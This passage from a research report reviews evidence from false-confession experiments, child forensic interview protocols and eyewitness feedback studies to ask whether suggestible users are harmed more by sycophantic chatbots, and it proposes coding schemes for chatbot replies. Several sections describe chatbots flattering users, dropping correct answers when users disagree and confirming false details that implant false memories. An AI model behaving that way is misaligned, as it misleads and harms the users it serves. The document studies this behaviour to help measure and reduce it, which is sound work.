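More suggestible participants also signed more often, but that alone doesn't show that suggestibility moderated the effect of the false evidence, because they might have signed more often with or without it. To show that sycophancy harms suggestible users more, a chatbot study would need to find that the difference in harm between the sycophantic model and the comparison model grows as suggestibility rises. Redlich and Goodman found this kind of result for age.

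### What sympathy does to innocent people

People in the computer-crash experiment may not have known whether they were innocent. Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, used an accusation that left no such doubt. They recruited 330 students and analysed data from 296. Each student solved logic problems beside a partner who was working with the researchers, and the rules required them to solve some problems alone. In only half of the sessions, the partner asked for help with one of these problems, and students who gave it broke the rules. The experimenter, who did not know which students were guilty, accused every student of sharing answers and asked them to sign an admission.

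He varied two tactics. One was minimisation, in which he expressed sympathy and offered excuses such as "I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was". The other was a deal, in which a student who signed would only have to come back for another session, while one who refused would face an annoyed professor.

| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
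| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

Sympathy and excuses alone tripled the rate of false confessions. Each figure for innocent students comes from only about 37 people, so 6% is about two people, and the exact multiples are uncertain. But the direction of the effect has held up in a meta-analysis of experiments cited by Kassin and colleagues. Compared with direct questioning, minimisation multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.6, and false evidence multiplied them by 2.9.

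Minimisation is the interrogation tactic closest to social sycophancy. Both involve telling people that what they did was understandable. In experiments that Kassin and colleagues describe, minimisation worked especially well after the interviewer had built rapport. People who read a minimising interrogation considered the tactic respectful and harmless, even though it led them to expect a lighter sentence. People can therefore approve of a conversation that misleads them, which is a reason not to treat users' ratings as evidence of safety.

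Welner and colleagues (2024) object that staged exercises with students and volunteers cannot reproduce a police interrogation or the pressure of a serious criminal case. The company behind the most widely taught interrogation method in the United States hosts their review on its website, but the objection is reasonable. It applies mostly to the confession rates. The experimenters randomly chose which students heard the excuses, so the excuses caused the extra confessions in that laboratory, whatever the rate would be in a police station.

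### Who appears in the case files

In a 2004 review, Kassin and Gudjonsson summarise the 125 proven false confessions that Drizin and Leo collected, all made in the United States between 1971 and 2002. Of the people who confessed, 63% were under 25 and 32% were under 18, while 22% had an intellectual disability and 10% had a diagnosed mental illness. Murder cases accounted for 81% of the confessions.

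By 2024, the American National Registry of Exonerations held more than 3,600 cases, and 13% of the people exonerated had confessed. The European registry, which opened that year, held 136 cases, and 37% of them involved false confessions. Kassin and colleagues conclude from the case archives that people under 21 and people with intellectual impairments are still over-represented among false confessors.

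Gudjonsson compared the suggestibility of people who said they had falsely confessed with that of several other groups. *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* (Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues, 2021) collected the results. The scores are for Total suggestibility, out of 35.

| Year | Alleged false confessors | Score | Comparison group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
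| 1984 | 12 | 10.5 | 8 suspects who denied everything | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 100 | 11.4 | 104 other forensic referrals | 8.8 |
| 1991 | 76 | 12.2 | 38 offender patients | 8.6 |
| 1991 | The same 76 | 12.2 | 15 suspects who resisted interrogation | 4.1 |
| 1991 | 20 | 10.9 | 20 suspects who resisted interrogation | 3.9 |
| 1996 | 58 | 9.0 | 213 other Icelandic prisoners | 9.4 |

The false confessors' average stays between 9 and 12, while the comparison groups range from 3.0 to 9.4, so most of the variation in the gap comes from the choice of comparison group. Suspects who withstood an interrogation are unusually resistant, so comparing confessors with them exaggerates how unusual the confessors are. The 1996 study, which drew both groups from a general prison population, found no difference in suggestibility and a small one in compliance (10.6 against 9.4 out of 20).

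Ana's 11 is typical of the alleged false confessors, even though it is unremarkable in the general population.

Kassin and colleagues report that the appeal court judged high suggestibility or compliance to be the most salient risk factor in 19 of 34 British wrongful convictions based mainly on confessions. But this evidence has a circularity problem, because a high score on tests of these traits can help persuade a court to overturn a conviction. Innocent people with average scores may still be in prison and so missing from these cases.

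### How well the scores predict confessing

Otgaar and colleagues combined the available studies. In computer-crash experiments, people who signed scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on suggestibility than people who refused (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.55). They scored only 0.12 higher on compliance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gaps in the field studies were much larger, at 1.09 standard deviations for suggestibility and 1.28 for compliance, but these averages include the comparisons with resisters, and nobody knows how many of the alleged false confessors were innocent.

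If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.33 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen confessor outscores a randomly chosen non-confessor 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If a developer protected everyone who scored high enough to be in the top tenth of people who don't give way, it would protect only about 17% of those who do. With the field studies' gap of 1.09, it would protect about 42%.

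The evidence is weakest on changed beliefs, the outcome that matters most for chatbots. Otgaar and colleagues found no average difference in suggestibility between people who internalised their confession and people who did not, but that average combines two experiments with opposite results, 0.42 and −0.42. It is therefore unclear whether the Gudjonsson scale can predict who will come to believe a false accusation.

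Otgaar and colleagues conclude that suggestible people are more likely to confess falsely, and Kassin and colleagues agree. Their conclusion fairly reflects the direction of the evidence, but the link is too weak to pick out individual users.

A study at two English police stations comes closest to the design that chatbot researchers need. Clinical psychologists assessed more than 170 suspects before the police interviewed them, and researchers then analysed the tapes. Of the suspects, 58% confessed. Having a legal adviser and previous time in prison both strongly predicted denial, while illicit drug use in the 24 hours before arrest predicted confession. However, most interviews lasted under half an hour and involved little pressure, and the study did not separate true confessions from false ones.

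### Why experiments and case files point in different directions

Evidence from experiments mostly points to the interrogator's tactics as a cause of false confessions, while evidence from case files mostly points to the suspect's youth or disability. Much of this disagreement comes from the two methods, because a study can only detect the influence of something that varies within it.

In experiments, researchers vary the interrogation tactic but recruit similar people. Healthy students have a narrow range of suggestibility scores, which weakens any correlation between the scores and confessing. Case files have the opposite limitation, because nearly everyone in them faced extreme pressure. Where Drizin and Leo could find the length of the interrogation, it averaged 16.3 hours, while American investigators estimate that a typical one lasts 1.6 hours. Pressure therefore can't explain how the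 people in these files differ from one another, and their ages and diagnoses stand out.

Very strong or very weak pressure also hides differences between people. No trait could have predicted who would sign in the fast condition with a false witness, because every student signed, or who would confess to breaking the lamp, because nobody did. Similarly, suggestibility will seem irrelevant in a chatbot experiment if the sycophancy is strong enough to persuade everyone or too weak to persuade anyone. Researchers should test several strengths of sycophancy on people with a wide range of suggestibility scores.

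### Calculating over-representation

To decide whether young people are over-represented among false confessors, researchers need to know what share of the people police question are young. The over-representation ratio is a group's share of the cases (here, false confessions) divided by its share of the people exposed (here, those questioned). A ratio of 1 means the group appears as often as its exposure would predict.

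Minors made up 32% of Drizin and Leo's false confession cases. Suppose they were 8% of the suspects police questioned about similar crimes. A minor's risk of confessing falsely would then be 32 ÷ 8 = 4 times the average suspect's. The gap between minors and adults would be wider, because the average includes minors. An adult's risk would be 68 ÷ 92 = 0.74 times the average, so a minor's risk would be 4 ÷ 0.74, or about 5.4 times an adult's.

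The 8% is invented, because case collections record who confessed but not who else was questioned. If minors were 16% of the suspects questioned, the ratio would fall to 2, and if they were 32%, it would be 1. The 125 cases are consistent with all three percentages.

Dividing a group's share of cases by its share of the general population doesn't correct for how often police suspect its members. Black Americans are 13.6% of the US population but 53% of the first 3,200 people in the National Registry of Exonerations, a ratio of 3.9. They are similarly over-represented among false confessors. Yet Kassin and colleagues find little or no research showing that Black suspects give way more readily once an interrogation begins, and strong evidence that police are more likely to suspect Black people. Being suspected more often could therefore account for much of the ratio without any difference in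 susceptibility. Dividing by the number of suspects instead can still miss differences in how long or how harshly police question each group.

Selective discovery distorts the ratio even when exposure is known. Suppose minors make up 10% of the suspects questioned and 100 of 1,000 false confessions, so the true ratio is 1. Suppose also that lawyers take a special interest in children, so that 20% of the minors' false confessions come to light but only 5% of the adults'. The known cases are then 20 minors and 45 adults. Minors are 31% of them, almost the same as in Drizin and Leo's collection, and the ratio appears to be 3.1. In general, the observed ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the group's discovery rate and divided by the discovery rate for all false confessions.

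The real rates at which false confessions are discovered are unknown, but they are probably low and uneven. Kassin and Gudjonsson cite surveys in which 12% of Icelandic prisoners said they had falsely confessed at some time. In two samples of students whom police had questioned, 3.7% and 1.2% said the same. Many of these confessions were to theft or property damage, and people who had confessed to protect a friend seldom retracted their confessions. Such cases would rarely enter a collection in which four out of five confessions are to murder.

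The same unknowns affect clinical case series of chatbot users. If a fifth of the people in the reported cases had a history of psychosis, the ratio would still depend on how much of all chatbot use came from people with that history, and on whether doctors and journalists were more likely to notice their cases.

### What does not carry over to chatbots

A chatbot can't detain anyone or threaten them with prison, and users can close the window whenever they like. This removes the main motive for compliant confessions, which is escape. The large gap in compliance scores in the field studies may therefore be a poor guide to who is at risk from a chatbot. The confession rates don't apply to chatbots either, because they depend on the consequences of refusing to confess.

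Some of the conditions that contribute to false confessions can also arise outside a police station. People are often unsure what happened or who was to blame, and they may be tired or trust a confident answer. In a computer-crash experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, participants who had stayed awake all night were more likely to sign a false confession the next morning, and the odds were 4.5 times higher among those who reported feeling very sleepy. A person who talks to a chatbot until dawn could be temporarily vulnerable in the same way, even if they scored average on a suggestibility test after a good night's sleep.

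The direction of influence also differs. An interrogator has usually settled on a conclusion and tries to make the suspect abandon a denial. A sycophantic chatbot usually takes its conclusion from the user, who therefore has less reason to resist it.

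## How vulnerable witnesses are questioned, and what chatbot tests can borrow

Investigators often need accurate accounts from people who are easy to mislead, such as young children and adults with intellectual disabilities. Their main solution has been to control how the interviewer behaves. Their methods are useful for chatbot research because a developer can change a chatbot's replies but not how suggestible its users are.

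### Ranking questions by how much they suggest

The best-studied method is the NICHD Protocol, a structured interview for children who may be victims of abuse. Psychologists at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development developed it. Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007), in *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness*, sort an interviewer's prompts into types. The table ranks the main ones from least to most suggestive, with invented examples.

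| Type | What the interviewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Asks for an account without steering it | "Tell me everything that happened." |
| Cued invitation | Asks for more about something the child mentioned | "You mentioned a man. Tell me more about him." |
| Directive | Asks for one particular fact about something the child mentioned | "What colour was his coat?" |
| Option-posing | Raises a new detail for the child to confirm, deny or choose | "Was he angry?" |
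| Suggestive | Assumes something the child hasn't mentioned, or signals the expected answer | "He shouted at you, didn't he?" |

The first three types of question make children search their own memory. An option-posing question lets them pick from answers the interviewer has supplied, so a child who doesn't remember can guess.

The same question can be classified differently depending on what the child has already said. Brown, Lamb and colleagues (2013), in *The NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, give the example "Did it hurt when he touched you?", which is option-posing if the child has mentioned touching and suggestive if not. Even an invitation to talk about the ice arena is suggestive if the child hasn't mentioned one. Coders therefore have to read everything the child said before each question. Chatbot replies need to be coded in the same way, because "your sister shouted at you"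 is a paraphrase if Ana has just written that and a false detail if she hasn't.

### The protocol phase by phase

The 2021 text of the revised protocol, ISPCAN's *Revised Investigative Interview*, begins with introductions and then ordinary conversation. (ISPCAN is an international society for preventing child abuse.) The interviewer asks what the child likes doing, then asks about one pleasant and one unpleasant event, and avoids mentioning the place where the abuse may have happened.

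Next, the child practises the ground rules. The interviewer asks something the child can't know, such as what the interviewer had for breakfast. If the child guesses, the interviewer explains that the child wasn't there and so should answer "I don't know". The interviewer then makes an obvious mistake, such as calling a five-year-old boy a two-year-old girl, and the child practises correcting it. In terms of the Gudjonsson–Clark model, this practice weakens the child's sense that they ought to know the answer.

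The child then practises remembering by describing a recent event, such as a birthday party, from beginning to end. The interviewer turns to the suspected abuse only after this practice, starting with a vague prompt that something may have happened. The prompts become more specific only if the child doesn't raise the matter, and even the most specific ones leave out the suspect's name.

If the child reports something, the interviewer asks for the whole story, then for what happened between two moments the child has mentioned, then for more about particular details. After exhausting these invitations, the interviewer asks directive questions. The interviewer then takes a break, writes down any option-posing questions that still seem necessary, and tries to replace them with more open ones. After asking an option-posing question, the interviewer should return to an invitation such as "Tell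 me all about that". The interview ends with questions about who else knows, and then a neutral topic.

The revised version adds supportive remarks throughout, such as thanking the child for talking, because the original did little for reluctant children. *Effects of interviewer support on children's memory and suggestibility* (2019), a meta-analysis of 15 experiments, suggests that support makes children more accurate when it doesn't depend on their answers. The danger is selective praise, which shows children which answers the interviewer prefers and could push them to give those answers.

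### What the protocol changed

Lamb and colleagues report that, in field studies in four countries, interviewers who followed the protocol used at least three times as many open prompts as before and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones. Milne and De La Sablonnière-Griffin summarise two later comparisons in *Studies in two countries find continued support*, one of 50 protocol interviews with 50 others in Britain and one of 83 with 83 in Quebec. The protocol interviews contained roughly three times as many invitations, and children gave roughly four times as many details in response to them. The British result is more impressive because the comparison interviews followed official guidance that already recommended good practice.

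Prosecutors also seem to have found the interviews more useful. CrimeSolutions' *NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, a US Justice Department profile, describes a Salt Lake City study in which prosecutors filed charges in 52.0% of 729 cases that used the protocol and 40.7% of 551 earlier cases. But other things may have changed between the two periods, and a charge does not show that a child's account was accurate.

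To measure accuracy, researchers need to know what happened. Brown and colleagues arranged for 128 children aged 5 to 7 to pose for photographs in a pirate costume, and interviewed them four to six weeks later. About 88% of the details children gave in response to invitations were correct, compared with about 80% for both directive and suggestive questions. The figure for suggestive questions is surprisingly high. One likely reason is that the code for these questions depends on whether the child had already mentioned a detail, regardless of whether it was true. For example, an interviewer who asked the colour of a sword the child hadn't mentioned may have been asking about a real sword. A chatbot test should therefore record separately whether the chatbot added a detail and whether the detail was false.

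The same children also answered questions about a fictitious class trip to a fire station. Those who heard about the fictitious trip first were less accurate about the real event (77% compared with 85%). If one suggestive conversation can affect the next, chatbot researchers who give each participant several scenarios should randomise the order.

The evidence that the protocol changes how interviewers behave is stronger than the evidence that it makes children more accurate. *The accuracy of using open-ended questions in structured conversations with children* (2019), a systematic review of seven studies, concluded that open questions seem to produce more credible information, but that more research is needed to be sure.

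### How interviewers slip back

Interviewers often break rules they know. *Forensic interviewers' difficulty with invitations* cites research in which as few as 2% of an interviewer's substantive questions were invitations. The figure has reached 48% in the field when interviewers used the protocol and received regular feedback. Even in protocol interviews, about a quarter of the details come from option-posing and suggestive prompts.

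Lamb and colleagues describe a comparison of four training programmes. Interviewers who learned the theory, or the theory plus a structured way to build rapport, generally did little better than before. Those who received the full script and attended monthly reviews of their interviews improved, and adding individual feedback made no further difference. In a related study, interviewers asked fewer open questions in the six months after supervision ended and introduced narrow questions sooner.

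A developer that writes a rule against flattery and tests the model once before release is much like a police force that only sends its officers on a course. In the study by Jain and colleagues, memory profiles were associated with more sycophantic advice from two of three models, which is one reason to keep checking conversations after release.

An interviewer who avoids suggesting anything false may also miss real abuse. More than a third of suspected victims report no abuse in formal interviews, including some whose abuse is clearly supported by other evidence.

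### England's guidance for witnesses

In England and Wales, interviewers follow the Ministry of Justice's *Achieving Best Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (fourth edition, 2022, updated 2023). It covers child and adult witnesses but not suspects. It is advisory, though interviewers may have to justify in court any significant departure from it.

The interview has four phases: rapport, an uninterrupted account, questioning and closure. Interviewers start with open questions, then ask narrow factual ones, using forced-choice and leading questions only as a last resort. They should not repeat a question word for word, because the witness may conclude the first answer was wrong and change it, which is the behaviour Shift measures. They may reflect back what a witness has said, but should avoid showing approval or disapproval. At the end, they thank witnesses for their time and effort, without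 praising them for the information they gave.

Some vulnerable witnesses assume that the interviewer already knows what happened and only wants them to confirm it. Interviewers therefore explain that they weren't there and don't know. Carla, who thinks computers are impartial, has a similar misconception about her chatbot. The chatbot could tell her that it has only her side of the quarrel. It could also have her practise correcting it, as the NICHD Protocol does with children. Researchers could test whether either step makes her less likely to accept its verdict.

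The guidance also warns that some witnesses, especially people with learning disabilities, answer "yes" both to a question and to its opposite. A tester can check a chatbot for the same pattern by describing the quarrel once as Ana and once as her sister, and seeing whether it tells each of them that she was right.

Some witnesses need more help than careful wording provides. Registered intermediaries are impartial communication specialists who help vulnerable witnesses and justice professionals understand each other. Witnesses under 18 are eligible, as are adults whose evidence would probably suffer because of a mental disorder or a learning or physical disability. Before a trial, the judge and lawyers can hold a ground rules hearing, where they agree how to question the witness after hearing the intermediary's advice. They might ban questions that end in "didn't you?" or schedule regular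 breaks.

The Ministry of Justice's *The Witness Intermediary Scheme Annual Report 2025* counts 10,403 requests for intermediaries in 2025 and says the scheme matched 96.6% of them. Police and prosecutors gave feedback on 1,231 cases, and 99.6% of that feedback rated the service satisfactory or better. These figures do not measure whether intermediaries make testimony more accurate, and they leave out witnesses for whom nobody requested one. The Victims' Commissioner's *A voice for the voiceless* found that some eligible people are never offered an intermediary, and that use of the scheme varies across England and Wales.

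### Appropriate adults and the people police miss

Vulnerable suspects have a different safeguard, an "appropriate adult" who supports them, helps them communicate and checks that the police act fairly. This is often a relative or a trained volunteer. Since 2018, police have had to call one if they have any reason to think a suspect may be vulnerable, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2018). The Home Office's *PACE Code C 2023* (2023) also requires police to record whether there are signs that a detained person may be vulnerable. One of the criteria for vulnerability is being particularly prone to confusion or suggestibility.

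The safeguard depends on officers noticing who needs an appropriate adult. *There to Help 3* (Bath and Dehaghani, 2020) examines how often they did so in 2018/19, and Police Professional's *Vulnerable adults in police custody missing out on vital support, research shows* gives its main figures. Police recorded a need in 6.2% of more than 831,000 detentions of adults and 3.5% of more than 150,000 voluntary interviews, or about 57,000 cases in all. The estimated need was 384,000 cases, so police may have missed up to 327,000, or 85%.

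According to The Justice Gap, that estimate relies on a finding that 39% of adult suspects in custody have a mental disorder. Having a disorder is an imperfect sign that someone needs help in an interview, since some people with mild depression can follow questions well. An earlier report from the same charity, described in Police Professional's *'Significant shortcomings' in vulnerable adult suspect provision*, estimated that 11% of adult suspects need help. Applying that 11% to the 2018/19 total gives about 108,000 cases, of which police would have missed 47%.

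More recent figures don't settle how many vulnerable adults police miss. In an analysis of five forces published by the Nuffield Foundation (2023), police recorded 6% of 65,092 detained adults as vulnerable in 2022/23. The Home Office's *Police custody and pre-charge bail, year ending March 2025* (2026) puts the share at around 10%, though this can't be compared with earlier years because forces changed how they report vulnerability. If police record 10% of detained adults as vulnerable and are right about all of them, they miss 9% of vulnerable adults when the real share is 11%, and 74% when it is 39%.

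Even adults whom police identify as vulnerable don't always get help. Forces called an appropriate adult for 87% of them, and one attended for 81%, though the two figures come from different groups of forces. The 87% is probably too high, because the statistics count anyone for whom police called an appropriate adult as vulnerable, even if the officer had not recorded a vulnerability.

Screening by age is easier. Everyone under 18 counts as vulnerable automatically, and police called an appropriate adult for 96% of them.

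### Protecting everyone or screening first

Interviewers using the NICHD Protocol ask every child open questions first, which protects suggestible children without anyone having to identify them. The appropriate adult scheme screens people before adapting the interview, so it protects only those whom an officer identifies as vulnerable.

Supervisors can see a default safeguard weakening in the transcripts of ordinary interviews. Screening failures are harder to see, because the records don't distinguish the people police miss from everyone else. To count them, Bath and Dehaghani had to use an outside estimate of need.

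The default approach is easier with chatbots, since a developer can correct one model instead of supervising thousands of interviewers. Screening is probably harder, because a chatbot has only what the user types. Suggestibility scores would not solve this problem, since they only weakly predict who gives in during false-confession experiments.

A hypothetical example shows how much the benefit of screening depends on the share of vulnerable users it misses. Suppose a safeguard halves the harm to users whom screening identifies as vulnerable. If screening identifies 15% of vulnerable users, as police did on the higher estimate of need, the total harm to vulnerable users falls by only 7.5%. Changing the default model to cut everyone's harm by 10% would help them more. If screening identifies 53%, as on the lower estimate, the harm falls by about 26% and screening is the better choice.

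The two approaches can also be combined. In England, all witnesses get a phased interview, and some also get an intermediary. When a chatbot safeguard depends on screening, testers should report how often the screening misses vulnerable test users, and should establish those users' vulnerability independently. Otherwise the safeguard may look excellent because the test covers only users who triggered it.

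### A coding scheme for chatbot replies

Researchers can adapt the ranking of questions to score what a chatbot writes. Four codes cover the replies that matter most for sycophancy:

- **Open question:** asks the user for more without supplying an answer.
- **Neutral reflection:** repeats what the user said without judging it or making it stronger.
- **Unsupported confirmation:** endorses a claim or action when the facts the chatbot has don't justify it.
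- **Added false detail:** states or assumes something untrue that the user hadn't mentioned.

Suppose Ana writes that her sister accused her of never helping with their mother, that she hung up, and that her sister is probably jealous of her. The tester, who wrote the scenario, knows that both sisters were at fault and that neither shouted. The chatbot's reply has four sentences.

| Sentence in the reply | Code | Reason |
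|---|---|---|
| "She said you never help, and you hung up." | Neutral reflection | Repeats Ana's account |
| "You're right, she's jealous of you." | Unsupported confirmation | Ana gave no evidence of jealousy |
| "Nobody should have to put up with a sister who shouts." | Added false detail | Assumes shouting that didn't happen |
| "What happened before she said that?" | Open question | Leaves Ana to describe her own part |

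The third sentence of the reply is the one most likely to explain why, a week later, Ana remembers shouting. A judge model that gave the whole reply a single sycophancy score could easily overlook that sentence, because the whole reply sounds sympathetic.

Coders should score each sentence separately and allow more than one code, since a sentence can confirm one claim while adding another. They also need an "other" category for corrections, useful information and deserved agreement, or they would penalize a chatbot for correctly telling users they are right. In real conversations, nobody has an independent account of the quarrel, so coders can mark a detail as added but often can't tell whether it is false.

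Brown and colleagues had two people independently code a fifth of their transcripts. Agreement on prompt types was 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Coders of chatbot replies will probably agree less often, because deciding whether Ana's evidence justifies a confirmation takes more judgement than checking whether a child has mentioned a sword. A pilot study should measure agreement on that decision separately, and the coders shouldn't know which model wrote each reply.

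### Where the analogy breaks down

Interview protocols mainly stop interviewers from adding content, while a sycophantic chatbot often amplifies what the user supplied. Ana wrote that her sister was "probably" jealous, and the chatbot dropped the "probably". If Ana then writes that her sister has always been jealous, and the chatbot agrees that this explains their whole childhood, her suspicion has become a theory even though the chatbot made no new accusation. A count of added details could miss most of this, so coders should also record who first made each claim and whether the chatbot's version is stronger than the user's.

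Neutrality is also safer in an interview than in a chat. Investigators can check a witness's account against other evidence before anyone acts on it, but a chatbot user may act on the conversation straight away. If a user writes that they plan to stop taking their insulin, a neutral reflection doesn't challenge the plan, and the user may read it as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found people often do with neutral replies. Interviewers should avoid correcting a witness's account, but a good chatbot has to correct some users, so the scheme should count a neutral reflection as harmless only when nothing in the user's message needs correcting.

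Open questions have a similar limit. They help witnesses because a witness may have an accurate memory to retrieve. A user who believes he is trapped in a false universe has no such memory, and a chatbot that says "tell me more" could lead him to elaborate the belief.

The analogy is closest when the chatbot supplies facts, for example by assuming that the sister shouted, or when it praises selectively. The rule against selective praise concerns approval more than added content, so experiments on praise and confirming feedback are more relevant to sycophancy than most research on leading questions.

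## What suggestibility means when the machine agrees with the user

The Gudjonsson scale tests whether a participant gives way when an interviewer introduces a falsehood, whereas in a sycophantic conversation the chatbot gives way to the user's claim. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests in which models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. The scale's Shift score measures much the same behaviour in people. The scale therefore measures how people respond to a kind of pressure that a sycophantic chatbot rarely applies.

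Suppose a fifth user, Ed, who would score 2 on the scale, has also quarrelled with his sister. He is sure she was at fault and would dismiss anyone who disagreed, but when the chatbot takes his side, he has nothing to resist. From Ana's score of 11, we can infer that she would accept more misleading questions than Ed, but not which of them would be more affected by hearing "you're right".

### Four premises

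To conclude that sycophancy does more harm to people with high suggestibility scores, one needs four premises:

1. High scorers accept falsehoods from an interviewer more readily than low scorers do.
2. They also accept falsehoods more readily from other sources, including chatbots.
3. Agreement changes beliefs in the same way as leading questions do, so the people most open to one are most open to the other.
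4. High scorers receive at least as much sycophancy as other users.

If all four hold, and a given change in belief does everyone the same damage, then high scorers suffer more.

People with high Gudjonsson scores accept an interviewer's falsehoods almost by definition, since that is how they earn points. It is less clear whether they accept falsehoods from other sources. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, review half a century of research on the misinformation effect, in which people report misleading information as their own memory. They describe studies in which people who absorbed false details about a video were not especially likely to misremember word lists or things they had only imagined. They therefore doubt that a high score predicts suggestibility in other situations. But a chatbot conversation is more like an interview than a word list is, so the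 premise may hold in part.

High scorers may also receive less sycophancy than others. TechRadar's *Chatbots respond not just to what you ask, but how you ask* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which chatbots were more likely to echo a view if the user sounded certain of it, for example by writing "I'm convinced". The results of Bhattacharjee and colleagues on openness to disagreement are consistent with this. Ed sounds certain when he writes, and Ana probably doesn't. Du and colleagues propose a theory in which sceptical users receive less flattery and users with high self-esteem receive more in some contexts.

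The remaining premise is that agreement works like a leading question. Leading questions work on people who need an answer and don't have one, whereas agreement gives people who already have an answer a reason to stop doubting it. The best evidence on whether the two are alike comes from experiments in which an interviewer confirmed what people had said.

### Experiments on confirming feedback

*Interviewing Witnesses* (Zaragoza and colleagues, 2001) describes the experiment closest to sycophancy, because the participants supplied the false content themselves. Adults watched a video, and an interviewer then made them answer questions about things they had not seen, so they had to invent answers. The interviewer told them that some of these answers were correct and responded to the rest with a neutral "O.K." A week later, participants had false memories of events they had knowingly made up,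 and confirmation made this more common. Each participant received both kinds of response, so differences between people can't explain the effect of confirmation.

Confirmation can also change how sure people remember having been. Wells and Bradfield (1998) asked people who had watched a filmed event to pick the culprit from a line-up that did not include him, so every choice was wrong. The experimenter told some of them "Good, you identified the suspect", told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing. Witnesses told they were right remembered having been more certain when they chose. They also remembered having had a better view of the culprit and having paid closer attention to him, although the feedback could not have changed either.

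Wells, Olson and Charman (2003), in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, found the same effects in 253 students, even when confirmation came 48 hours after the choice. Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014), in *The Eyewitness Post-Identification Feedback Effect 15 Years Later*, combined studies with 7,000 participants and found large effects. Slides from the US National Academies report that confirmation raised witnesses' ratings of how good a view they had by 0.58 standard deviations, and of how closely they paid attention by 0.48. If ratings follow a bell curve, the first difference means that a randomly chosen witness who received confirmation would report a better view than one who received none 66% of the time. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* extends the finding to 134 real-crime witnesses at a British identification suite.

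These results complicate chatbot studies. If researchers ask Ana after the conversation how sure she was before it, the chatbot's agreement may have changed her answer, so they should ask her beforehand. But asking beforehand may also protect her from the chatbot's influence. In a 1999 experiment that Wells and colleagues describe, witnesses spent three minutes thinking privately about how certain they were and how good their view had been before hearing any feedback, and this largely erased the feedback's effect. A study that asks everyone beforehand could therefore underestimate the harm to ordinary users, who don't stop to rate their certainty. Researchers could ask only half the participants, chosen at random, and check whether the other half end up surer of themselves.

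Praise can lead children to make false claims, even absurd ones. *The Effects of Reinforcement on Children's Mundane and Fantastic Claims* (Garven and Wood, 2000) reports an experiment with 120 children aged 5 to 7 who had met a visitor in their classroom. When the interviewer rewarded allegations, children made false ones against the visitor 35% of the time, compared with 12% without the reward. For fantastic events, such as being taken from school in a helicopter, the rates were 52% with the reward and 5% without. The children repeated the allegations in a second interview, after the rewards had stopped. However, the interviewer chose which answers to reward, whereas a sycophantic chatbot usually rewards whatever the user already thinks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how strongly praise works than of how it would affect Ana.

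### A chatbot that confirms false answers

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment with a chatbot in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups. Three groups answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One group answered in a survey, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third answered a chatbot instructed to agree and give encouragement. One misleading question was about a camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot. If a participant said there was such a camera, the encouraging chatbot called the answer correct, elaborated on it and praised their attention to detail. The table gives the share of the five false details that participants later remembered as true.

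| Questioning | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the 9.6-point gap between them, about half a false memory per person, measures the effect of their replies. The replies both agreed with the user and repeated the false details, and Loftus and colleagues report that repetition alone makes misinformation more effective. Agreement may therefore account for only part of the gap.

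In this experiment the chatbot first suggests the falsehood and then confirms it. Suggestibility could matter here even if high scorers respond to praise the same way as everyone else, because someone who accepts more misleading questions gives the chatbot more false answers to confirm. Zaragoza's participants invented their own answers, so this explanation would not apply to them. No experiment seems to have given people the Gudjonsson scale and then confirmed claims they came up with themselves. Delayed suggestibility would probably predict the result better than Yield, because it also depends on people forgetting where a detail came from.

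### A better argument for the same conclusion

High scorers could be harmed more by sycophancy even if agreement affects everyone equally, because they may respond more to the comparison model.

Suppose Ana is 60% sure that her sister was at fault in an argument, and Ed is 90% sure that his was. A sycophantic chatbot's reply raises each of them by 5 points, to 65% and 95%. A franker reply would have included the fact that each had hung up on their sister, which would have brought Ana down to 40% and Ed down to 88%. Compared with the franker reply, the harm from sycophancy is 25 points for Ana and only 7 for Ed, because the correction would have moved Ana more. Compared with a reply that gave no opinion and changed neither view, the harm is 5 points each.

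This argument holds even if agreement doesn't work like a leading question. It assumes that people who accept falsehoods also accept true corrections. The Gudjonsson scale doesn't test this directly, although its Shift score counts changes of answer in both directions. If the argument is right, suggestibility should moderate the effect of sycophancy strongly when the comparison model pushes back and only weakly when it stays neutral. A study would need both comparison models to test this.

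A suggestible user can also be swayed by other people. If Ana's sister calls and explains her side, Ana may change her mind again, while Ed won't. The danger to Ana is greatest if she talks only to the chatbot. Flattery could also make a user harder to correct, since Szpitalak and Polczyk found that praise made people less suggestible.

### Other traits that could matter more

Suggestibility is one of several traits that might moderate the effects of sycophancy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, none of the traits they measured, including agreeableness and AI use, significantly moderated its effect on how people perceived the AI. That result doesn't cover sycophancy's effect on users' beliefs, which other traits may moderate.

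People who badly want approval should respond most to a chatbot that gives it, but the evidence from memory research is mixed. Loftus and colleagues cite work linking false memories to cooperativeness and dependence on reward, particularly among people with weaker cognitive abilities. They also cite a review that found agreeable people less susceptible to misinformation.

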